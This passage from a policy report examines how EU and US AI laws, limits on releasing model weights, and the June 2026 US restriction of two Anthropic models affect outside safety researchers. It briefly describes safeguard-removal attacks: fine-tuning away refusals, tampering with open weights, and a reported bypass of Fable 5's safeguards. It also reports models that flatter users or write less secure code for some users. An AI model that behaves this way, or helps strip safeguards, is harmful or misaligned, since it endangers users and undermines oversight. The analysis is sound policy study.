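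The open-source exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models trained with less as posing systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous capabilities, manage the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties require staff and money that few academic groups have, though a group that could afford 9,600 chips for a month could presumably afford to meet some of them.

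### What if a university fine-tunes somebody else's model?

Outside researchers mostly work on models built by others, so the rules for people who modify models matter more to them than the rules for developers.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, suppose a university downloads a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The original run therefore took:

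6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The threshold for a modification is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would take the university about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Fine-tuning for all 30 days of the earlier 64-chip run would reach only about 3% of the threshold.

The answer could change if the university doesn't know how much compute the developer used. If a modifier can't be expected to know that figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the 30-day run is only 2% of that. For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which the 64 chips would pass in 15 days. The same month of work on the same model could therefore be far below the limit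 or twice the limit, depending on whether the university can work out the original compute. It usually can if the developer has published the number of parameters and tokens.

A university that passed the limit would have to document only its own changes to the model, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it added. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties. None of this applies if the modified model is solely for scientific research.

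Compute is a poor measure of some changes that safety researchers make. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and the one-third rule is only an indicator of this. As the GPT-3.5 experiment showed, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals, which takes almost no compute but could make the model much more dangerous. A regulator could argue that anyone who publishes such a model has changed its systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, and mentions the one-third threshold. A group has little to worry about if it keeps its modified model in the lab, but has a reason to get legal advice if it wants to publish it.

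Researchers who fine-tune through a company's API are probably in an even safer position, because the company keeps control of the weights. The Commission notes that this control may help determine who made the modification.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all add the compute from later changes to the compute from the original training run. If a university fine-tuned an open-weight model that had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the result could count as a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The university hasn't, so the natural reading is that it has no duties under those laws. Illinois left those words out and refers only to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A court would probably still find that the university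 has no duties, since it would be odd to treat a few hours of fine-tuning as frontier development, but the Illinois wording makes that harder to argue.

### Published weights, partnerships and large nonprofit models

**A university publishes a research model.** Suppose a university in Munich uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model for a study, then uploads the weights so that others can check the results. The model was exempt before the upload, but afterwards there are good arguments on both sides. The Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, which can include free distribution. Anyone could build a product on the model, so it's harder to say that research is its sole purpose. But the Act covers only distribution "in the course of a commercial activity", and publishing weights alongside a paper doesn't look like one. The Commission's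 reason for raising the 10^23 threshold also favours the university.

The guidelines don't settle this, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A research-only licence supports the university's claim that the model is for research, but if that claim fails, the university can't use the open-source exemption. A fully open licence secures that exemption but weakens the claim that research is the sole purpose. The open licence seems the safer choice, since at worst the university would have to write a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. That is manageable for a group that kept records of its data, but much harder for one that scraped the web and kept none.

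If a company hires a university to build a model and releases it under the company's name, the company is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. A university that coordinates a project could therefore have legal duties for a model that its industrial partner wanted to sell. The partners can reduce this risk by agreeing at the start who will release the model.

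The New York exemption would cover only the academic research of such a university, and not the company. The company's revenue normally wouldn't count as the university's, because the state laws combine two organisations' revenues only when one controls the other or the same owner controls both. A research contract rarely gives that kind of control.

Suppose a nonprofit trains an open model with 30 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 11 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, about a ninth of its threshold for systemic risk and about 1% of the American threshold. The nonprofit has no duties under the three state laws, even though none of them exempts nonprofits.

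The nonprofit's position is weaker in Europe, where a "provider" can be any legal person or public body, so nonprofit status alone does not exempt it. It could argue that its releases aren't commercial, but if it regularly publishes models for businesses to use, that argument would be harder to make than for a one-off academic model. If it released a model under a fully open licence, it would still need the copyright policy and the training summary, but it would be exempt from the other duties. It would lose that exemption if it offered the model only through its own paid website or charged companies for a separate licence. Both are obvious ways to pay for its next model, so the condition could limit how it raises money.

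### Do duties on developers still deter research?

Critics worry that rules for developers will also hold back people who don't build large models. In the amNewYork opinion piece *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*, Cameron Miller urged New York to support collaboration between universities and companies and to protect open-source research. He argued that existing laws already covered many of the harms that worried legislators. According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), a group of technology companies and academic institutions probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill in about a month. The advertisements may have reached more than two million people.

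Duties on developers could harm researchers who have none in at least two ways. A developer might decide that publishing a model is no longer worth the trouble, leaving researchers with one fewer model to study. Or a university's lawyers might advise against a project because they can't tell whether a law applies. The second worry is more plausible in Europe, where the answer can depend on a licence or on what counts as commercial activity.

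The reply to critics is that the thresholds exempt almost all academic work. This is strongly supported for the US laws, since a lab with 64 chips would have to run them for over a century to reach 10^26 FLOP. In the EU, it's true of nearly all fine-tuning and most models that universities train from scratch. But it doesn't fully answer the critics, because exempting researchers doesn't stop a large developer from withholding a model.

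The opposition to the RAISE Act shows what some academics and institutions feared, but it isn't evidence that research declined. The two sides were also partly arguing about different versions of the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Objections to the 2025 bill may not apply to the law that takes effect in 2027. It is also too early to measure most of these effects, because the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

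A broader exemption for research would reduce the legal uncertainty, but companies also do a great deal of research, and loose wording could let them avoid safety duties by calling a commercial project scientific. New York avoids this by exempting particular institutions, which leaves out nonprofits and universities elsewhere. The EU bases its exemption on the model's purpose, which is fairer to independent researchers but harder to judge.

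### Why an exemption doesn't provide access

Exempting researchers from a law's duties doesn't require anyone else to help them. A Columbia interpretability group is exempt from the RAISE Act, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to examine Claude's activations, and Anthropic's terms of service still apply to the group.

The laws require developers to share information, but mostly not with outside researchers. In the EU, a provider must give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, and a separate set to companies that build products on the model. A researcher who only wants to study the model has no right to either. Providers must also publish the training summary, which may help researchers who don't know how a model was made, like several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees.

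The state laws also remove one small obstacle to sharing models. A developer must publish its report when it "deploys" a frontier model, but giving the model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. Illinois also exempts access given mainly for "researching." A company can so give a university early access without having to publish anything first, but the laws don't require it to give access.

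Europe's open-source exemption gives developers more reason to provide access, because they qualify only if they publish the weights. But it saves them only some documentation and perhaps the cost of a representative. It also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which are the ones outside safety researchers most want to examine.

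## What would limits on releasing model weights do to safety research?

None of the laws described so far forbids developers from publishing a model's weights. A limit could be a ban, a licence requirement, or a delay until the model passes a safety test. Outside researchers would then get the weights of some newer models late or never.

### The argument against limits

People who oppose limits for the sake of research need all four of these claims to be true: much safety research requires access to weights, developers won't offer equivalent access by other means, older open-weight models are poor substitutes for new ones, and the lost research would be worth more than the misuse prevented.

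The earlier counts of papers suggest that much safety research needs weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits DeepSeek's release of its R1 model with enabling independent safety research close to the frontier. But research that needs weights doesn't always need those of the strongest model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. A release limit at that threshold wouldn't affect such models, and few university labs can work with anything much larger. A limit based on what a model can do would restrict researchers more, because small models keep getting more capable and might eventually reach it.

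The record so far supports the claim about access. External evaluators often had only black-box access in January 2026, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. However, this record only shows what companies offer voluntarily. A law that limited release could also require developers to give researchers structured access, which would make their past reluctance matter much less. The danger for researchers is that a legislature could easily limit release without requiring that access.

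Whether older models are good enough depends partly on how far behind they are. Open-weight models currently trail closed ones by months, and the gap is that small only because developers keep publishing. If a rule delayed every release by a year, a gap of six months would become 18 months. A permanent ban above a fixed level of capability would be worse, since the gap would grow for as long as closed models improved. Supporters of limits can reply that they want only a delay. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) accepts that a model too risky to publish at first may become safe to publish once society has better defences.

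The claim that the lost research would outweigh the misuse is the weakest of the four, because nobody has measured either. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) calls for more attention to marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do without it. Casper and O'Brien's team says it's still unclear how large this extra risk is compared with closed models. This uncertainty doesn't automatically favour release, because someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps to start a pandemic can reasonably oppose releasing it, however much interpretability research it would allow.

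Some misuse is already well documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A limit aimed at the largest language models would probably not have prevented this, because image generators need far less compute.

### The argument for limits

Seger and colleagues argue that some future models will be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Their main reasons are that nobody can undo a release, users can remove the safeguards, and researchers can get much of what they need in safer ways.

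A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can stop offering a model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working for both researchers and criminals.

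Users can easily remove the safeguards of an open-weight model by switching off any filter that runs alongside it and training away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked models designed to resist such training, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that lasted thousands of steps.

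A more promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. One team did this with less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, though its filter also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, but one attempt on gpt-oss didn't work. One filtered model could also still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a text containing the answers.

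Developers of open-weight models report little about safety filtering or tests of deliberate tampering. Casper's team looked at popular models released in 2025 by ten organisations. Six of the ten came with at least a brief description of safety filtering, but only gpt-oss came with published tampering tests. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them. Outside researchers can run such tests if they have the weights, so limiting release could slow the work that would make release safer, though they could still do much of it on smaller models.

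Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that closed models have the same weakness. The fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed as few as ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20. He concludes that limits on weights don't address the underlying problem. But a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data, ban a customer or close the service, as OpenAI is now doing, and nobody can do that to a downloaded copy. His example is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services as well, but it doesn't show that limits on weights are useless.

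Supporters of open models often compare them to open-source software, where public code lets volunteers find and fix bugs. Seger and her co-authors think the comparison is misleading. A flaw in an AI model can take a long time to study and may have no simple fix. A developer who does fix it can't make everyone install the new version, and criminals have good reason to keep the old one. This weakens the case for letting everyone inspect a model but doesn't eliminate it, because a flaw that researchers find in an open-weight model may also exist in closed ones.

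Structured access is the part of the argument that matters most to outside researchers. Seger and her co-authors concede that the alternatives to open release have shortcomings. For now, structured access mostly means working on the developer's terms, because the technical compromises are still immature. A developer could, for example, let researchers run some layers of a model on their own machines and keep the rest. The two sides would then have to exchange data for every word the model produced, which is slow, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. A developer could also publish an encrypted model, but existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of a 70-billion-parameter model.

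Elizabeth Seger also contributed to the 2026 paper with Casper, which expresses the belief that a good future will need both proprietary and open-weight models. That is compatible with her earlier view, which was only about some highly capable models.

### Would limits push the risk elsewhere?

Gomes also argues that limits can move risk to places where regulators see less of it. If people can't get a model legally, they may use unapproved tools or turn to suppliers that Western rules don't cover. He points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools.

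These examples show that people evade bans on chips and on workplace chatbots, but not how many would evade a limit on weights or how much harm would follow. Universities are unlikely to evade such a limit. If evasion is common, the people who lose access will mostly be those who obey the rules, including nearly all academic safety researchers.

Gomes would prefer to build safeguards into computer chips, which could record large training runs and prove what software was running. But one of his proposed rules would tie the most capable models to approved installations to prevent unauthorized copying. A developer probably couldn't follow that rule and still let anyone download the weights. Outside researchers might also lack the right equipment. Most existing systems of this kind run on ordinary processors, and in one set of tests graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast.

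### SB 1047 and an untested prediction

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that could have shown how limits on release affect research. It covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

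SB 1047 would have let developers release model weights but required them to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken over the developer's duties only after spending more than $10 million. If a hobbyist removed a model's refusals for $50 and somebody used the result in an attack, the original developer might have had to defend its decision to publish the weights. A company that kept its weights private would have faced less legal risk.

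Academics disagreed about what this would do to research. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities, which depend on open models for research and teaching. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three other prominent AI researchers, supported it. The bill's defenders replied that no academic group spends $100 million on a model, and that amendments had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled.

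The point about cost doesn't resolve the worry that Meta or another company would stop publishing models for universities to use. But the immediate loss would probably have been small. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open-weight model at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 38% of the bill's threshold. Any loss would have come later, as new models passed the threshold, or from companies that became cautious before then.

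Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Because the bill never took effect, both sides' predictions about research remain untested. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, doesn't test them either because it doesn't prohibit any release.

### What has US policy said since then?

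Two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify limits on open weights or to rule out future limits. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing risk and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access.

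In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But as of July 2026 it had not formally repealed the rule, according to the National Law Review, so the Commerce Department could revive the controls without notice. The controls would affect a company that wanted to share closed weights with a foreign university, but not one that published its weights openly.

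The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, partly because academic research relies on them, and left developers to decide whether to publish their models. A year later the debate had moved to Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a general ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes other options, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories and liability for American companies that host their models.

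Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions". They argued that open weights let researchers around the world examine models, find weaknesses and build safeguards, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. OpenAI later signed the letter, although the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

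Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open-weight models, because it sells the chips they run on. In remarks collected by CSET, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who supports open models, accused some large companies' lobbyists of exaggerating the dangers of AI to avoid competition from open source.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models now come mainly from China, and estimates of how far they trail the best American models vary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several of them, and the National Law Review summarises two of its results. *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, in The News International, gives a third estimate.

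| Estimate | Models compared with the frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| The News International, July 2026 | Chinese models in general | About 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | Just over 4 months |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because people measure it differently. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the gap measured by release dates is about four months.

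The gap also depends on the skill. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, but it trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests. An open-weight model can therefore be a good substitute in a study of coding agents but a poor one in a study of hacking.

The same difference affects the case for limits. In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, whose hacking ability worried the US government. If open-weight models trailed by six to eight months in hacking, one would match Mythos 5 between December 2026 and February 2027. Kimi K3's results suggest that it will take longer, which would give governments more time to decide on limits and researchers more time to test defences.

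### What can one country's rule achieve?

Chinese models change the effect of an American rule because researchers and criminals can both use them in place of American ones. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are based on Qwen.

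The table compares four possible rules. It assumes that existing copies stay available and that universities obey the law.

| Rule | What American outside researchers lose | What a determined criminal loses |
|---|---|---|
| The US limits release by American developers | New American weights, though Chinese ones remain | Little, because Chinese weights remain |
| The US bans the use of Chinese models | Most of the strongest open-weight models | Very little, because a criminal can ignore the ban |
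| China limits release by Chinese developers | Most new weights close to the frontier | Mostly the same weights |
| Both countries limit release | Almost all new weights close to the frontier | Almost all of them, except through theft or leaks |

An American limit on release would therefore harm research less than it would have in 2023, but it would also prevent less misuse. A ban on using Chinese models looks like the worst option for safety research, since it would take the models away from researchers but not from the people researchers worry about. Joint limits could prevent the most misuse but would also harm research the most, so structured access would matter far more under them.

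Chinese models are imperfect replacements for American ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found the Chinese models far easier to jailbreak, and that several of them write less secure code for some users than for others. Researchers can't learn much about how well an American model's safeguards work by studying a Chinese model with weaker ones. But those flaws make Chinese models worth studying, especially because so many American companies use them.

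China could also cut off the supply. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. *США запретили федеральным ведомствам использовать DeepSeek* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites an October Bloomberg report that China was considering export limits on 23 AI-related technologies, including some advanced models. American researchers who rely on Qwen or DeepSeek could lose access to future versions even if the US imposed no limits of its own.

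### What have governments and others proposed since October 2026?

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, along with tools that other companies had built with them. The department warned that using them could send sensitive data to China, as Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) reports. The order doesn't apply to universities. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and government scientists who test DeepSeek's models would presumably need one.

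A proposal from Congress could affect universities more directly. A November report by two House committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and government contract work, according to Al-Ahed News' *US Lawmakers Push to Ban Chinese AI Models in Federal Systems*, which draws on agency reports. Universities do a lot of contract work for the government, so such a ban could stop some of their projects from using Qwen. Its effect would depend heavily on whether it also covered research grants, and on whether it covered American models built on Chinese ones. A ban on those American models would be hard to enforce, because nobody can yet trace the origins of modified models on a large scale.

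The report also recommends that the US develop its own open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls this the report's one great idea and describes the report's account of the security risks as vague. More American open-weight models would help safety researchers whether or not the US restricted Chinese ones.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes a deal that would give outside researchers a predictable supply of open-weight models. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that few models may meet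 both conditions.

Congress may also revise its main AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, after Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes changes concerning incident reports, audits and state laws, but no limit on publishing weights. It also mentions a proposal from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power could be used to limit the release of weights if "deployment" included publishing them.

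### Does US free-speech law protect weights and research?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech, so nobody knows how it would treat model weights. Engadget's *CNBC*, a July 2026 article on Chinese models, suggests that the issue could make the government reluctant to restrict open ones.

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, because they serve mostly as instructions to a machine. People write and discuss the code that trains a model, but nobody discusses billions of weights one by one. By contrast, a court in a 1990s encryption case protected code that an academic had published to explain his ideas.

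That case also suggests the reply that safety researchers often publish weights, like data, so that others can check a result. Someone who trained a small deceptive model for a study and released it with the paper would have a better claim to protection than a company releasing a product. Mark and Scher also acknowledge the argument that a language model's function is to express things, which makes its function hard to separate from its expression.

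Even if weights are speech, a licensing system could still be lawful. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. It would be hard to argue that an unpublished letter, like the one that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, provides clear standards.

Courts would also ask whether the rule targeted particular content. If it didn't, the government would have to show that the rule served an important interest. A rule that tested whether a model gave instructions for biological weapons might count as targeting content, and would then have to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a careful law could pass either test. They favour restrictions on dangerous models, as does Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so lawyers who oppose such restrictions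 might read the same cases differently.

Academic research has much stronger protection. To make a university group's AI research secret and stop the group from publishing it, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A court accepted such an argument in 1979, when it stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher want the government to have more power, but they doubt that speculative dangers from AI would meet this standard.

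Free-speech law may protect a university group's right to publish what it learned from an old model, but it doesn't oblige a developer to give the group a new model's weights. The government would therefore find it easier to stop the group from getting the weights than to stop it from publishing.

A ban on Chinese models would also raise a First Amendment question, because the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. In January 2025, however, the Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because of the data the app collected about Americans. That reasoning applies fairly well to DeepSeek's own app but much less well to an open-weight model, which a university can run on its own computers without sending any data to China.

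## What happened to researchers when the US restricted two Claude models in June 2026?

The limits on weights described so far are mostly proposals, so their effect on research is mostly guesswork. In June 2026, the US government restricted who could use two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction lasted 18 days and gives some idea of how suddenly losing access to a frontier model affects researchers.

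| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | The public | A small number of trusted organisations |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down | None | None |
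| 26 June | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" | None | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | The public | Approved organisations only |

### From a voluntary framework to a ban in ten days

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), suggested a much gentler policy. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for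 releasing a model.

The order barely mentions outside researchers. It requires agencies to share the results of their classified tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate". According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials reportedly told the government testers at CAISI days later to stop publishing their evaluations. That would have deprived outside researchers of a useful source of information. But CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 became public, so the instruction either had exceptions or didn't last.

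Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the order, before the framework existed. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations it trusted.

On 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

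R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that customers sign up with an email address, don't state their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, allowed the organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic described the approved customers as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, a description that fits a power company much better than an AI safety group.

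Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, as it had been before the first letter. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

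### What were the government's reasons?

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as the law and policy site Just Security noted at the time. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic, officials' public remarks and journalists' unnamed sources.

Amazon's researchers had reported a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity experts are baffled by Trump's ban of Anthropic's new AI models* quotes David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, as saying that the government acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the problem. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted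 requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That is compatible with Sacks's account but doesn't confirm that Amodei refused to fix the problem.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the reported problem narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were just as capable in this respect. It said that no tester had found a method that defeated Fable 5's safeguards in general, and that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size, companies could release almost nothing. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

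The Center for AI Safety makes the best argument for the government. Anthropic had itself decided that the model was too dangerous for general release without safeguards. If people could easily get round those safeguards, the public version carried much of the same danger. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that limits on exporting frontier models might sometimes be warranted, but criticised how the White House had handled this case.

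Whether the danger justified the shutdown depends on how much the reported bypass unlocked. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and thought the government's response "seems way out of line" with them, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She is a respected expert, but she was judging a report, which Anthropic had shown her. Taking both models offline made it harder for outsiders to check the claim that had led to the shutdown, because an independent researcher could still test GPT-5.5 but could not repeat the same test on Fable 5.

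The benefit of the order also depends on how soon other developers catch up. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) reports security expert Bruce Schneier's estimate that other frontier models were at most a few months behind. If he is right, even a permanent restriction on these two models would have caused only a limited delay. A few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to fix software, but the order took away one of the tools they would have used.

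### Why did lawyers call the order novel?

The letter was an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without first writing a general rule or asking for public comment. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

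Mayer Brown's lawyers found this use of the provisions new in several respects. The export rule of January 2025 had covered model weights, but the June letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that other item.

The department also treated remote use as an export. When a researcher in Toronto sends Claude a prompt, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls and only text crosses the border. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought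 the department lacked this power.

A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the ban was broader than the reason given for it. The military-intelligence provision concerns a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, so a Canadian doctoral student needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer.

The order may still have been lawful. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its finding of risk. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objected more to the lack of limits on the government's discretion, and called the order a "standardless export letter". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Because the department lifted the controls so quickly, the courts may never decide whether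 it had the power to impose them.

### How would a deemed-export rule work in a university laboratory?

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). For example, a laboratory working with controlled equipment designs may need a licence before a student from certain countries can see them. Whether it needs one usually depends on the technology and the student's nationality. The June letter made only one distinction by nationality, between Americans and everyone else.

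Suppose an AI safety laboratory has ten members. The professor and two students are US citizens, a postdoctoral researcher has a green card, and six doctoral students hold student visas. The regulations don't count citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so those four could have used Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from the other six. The other six would have needed a licence, whether they came from China, India or Britain.

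Such a laboratory would not be unusual. People on temporary visas have earned more than half of US computer-science doctorates in recent years, according to the National Science Foundation's annual counts. The share can vary widely between groups, but few large groups could do without these students.

The table applies the letter to the work of this imaginary laboratory.

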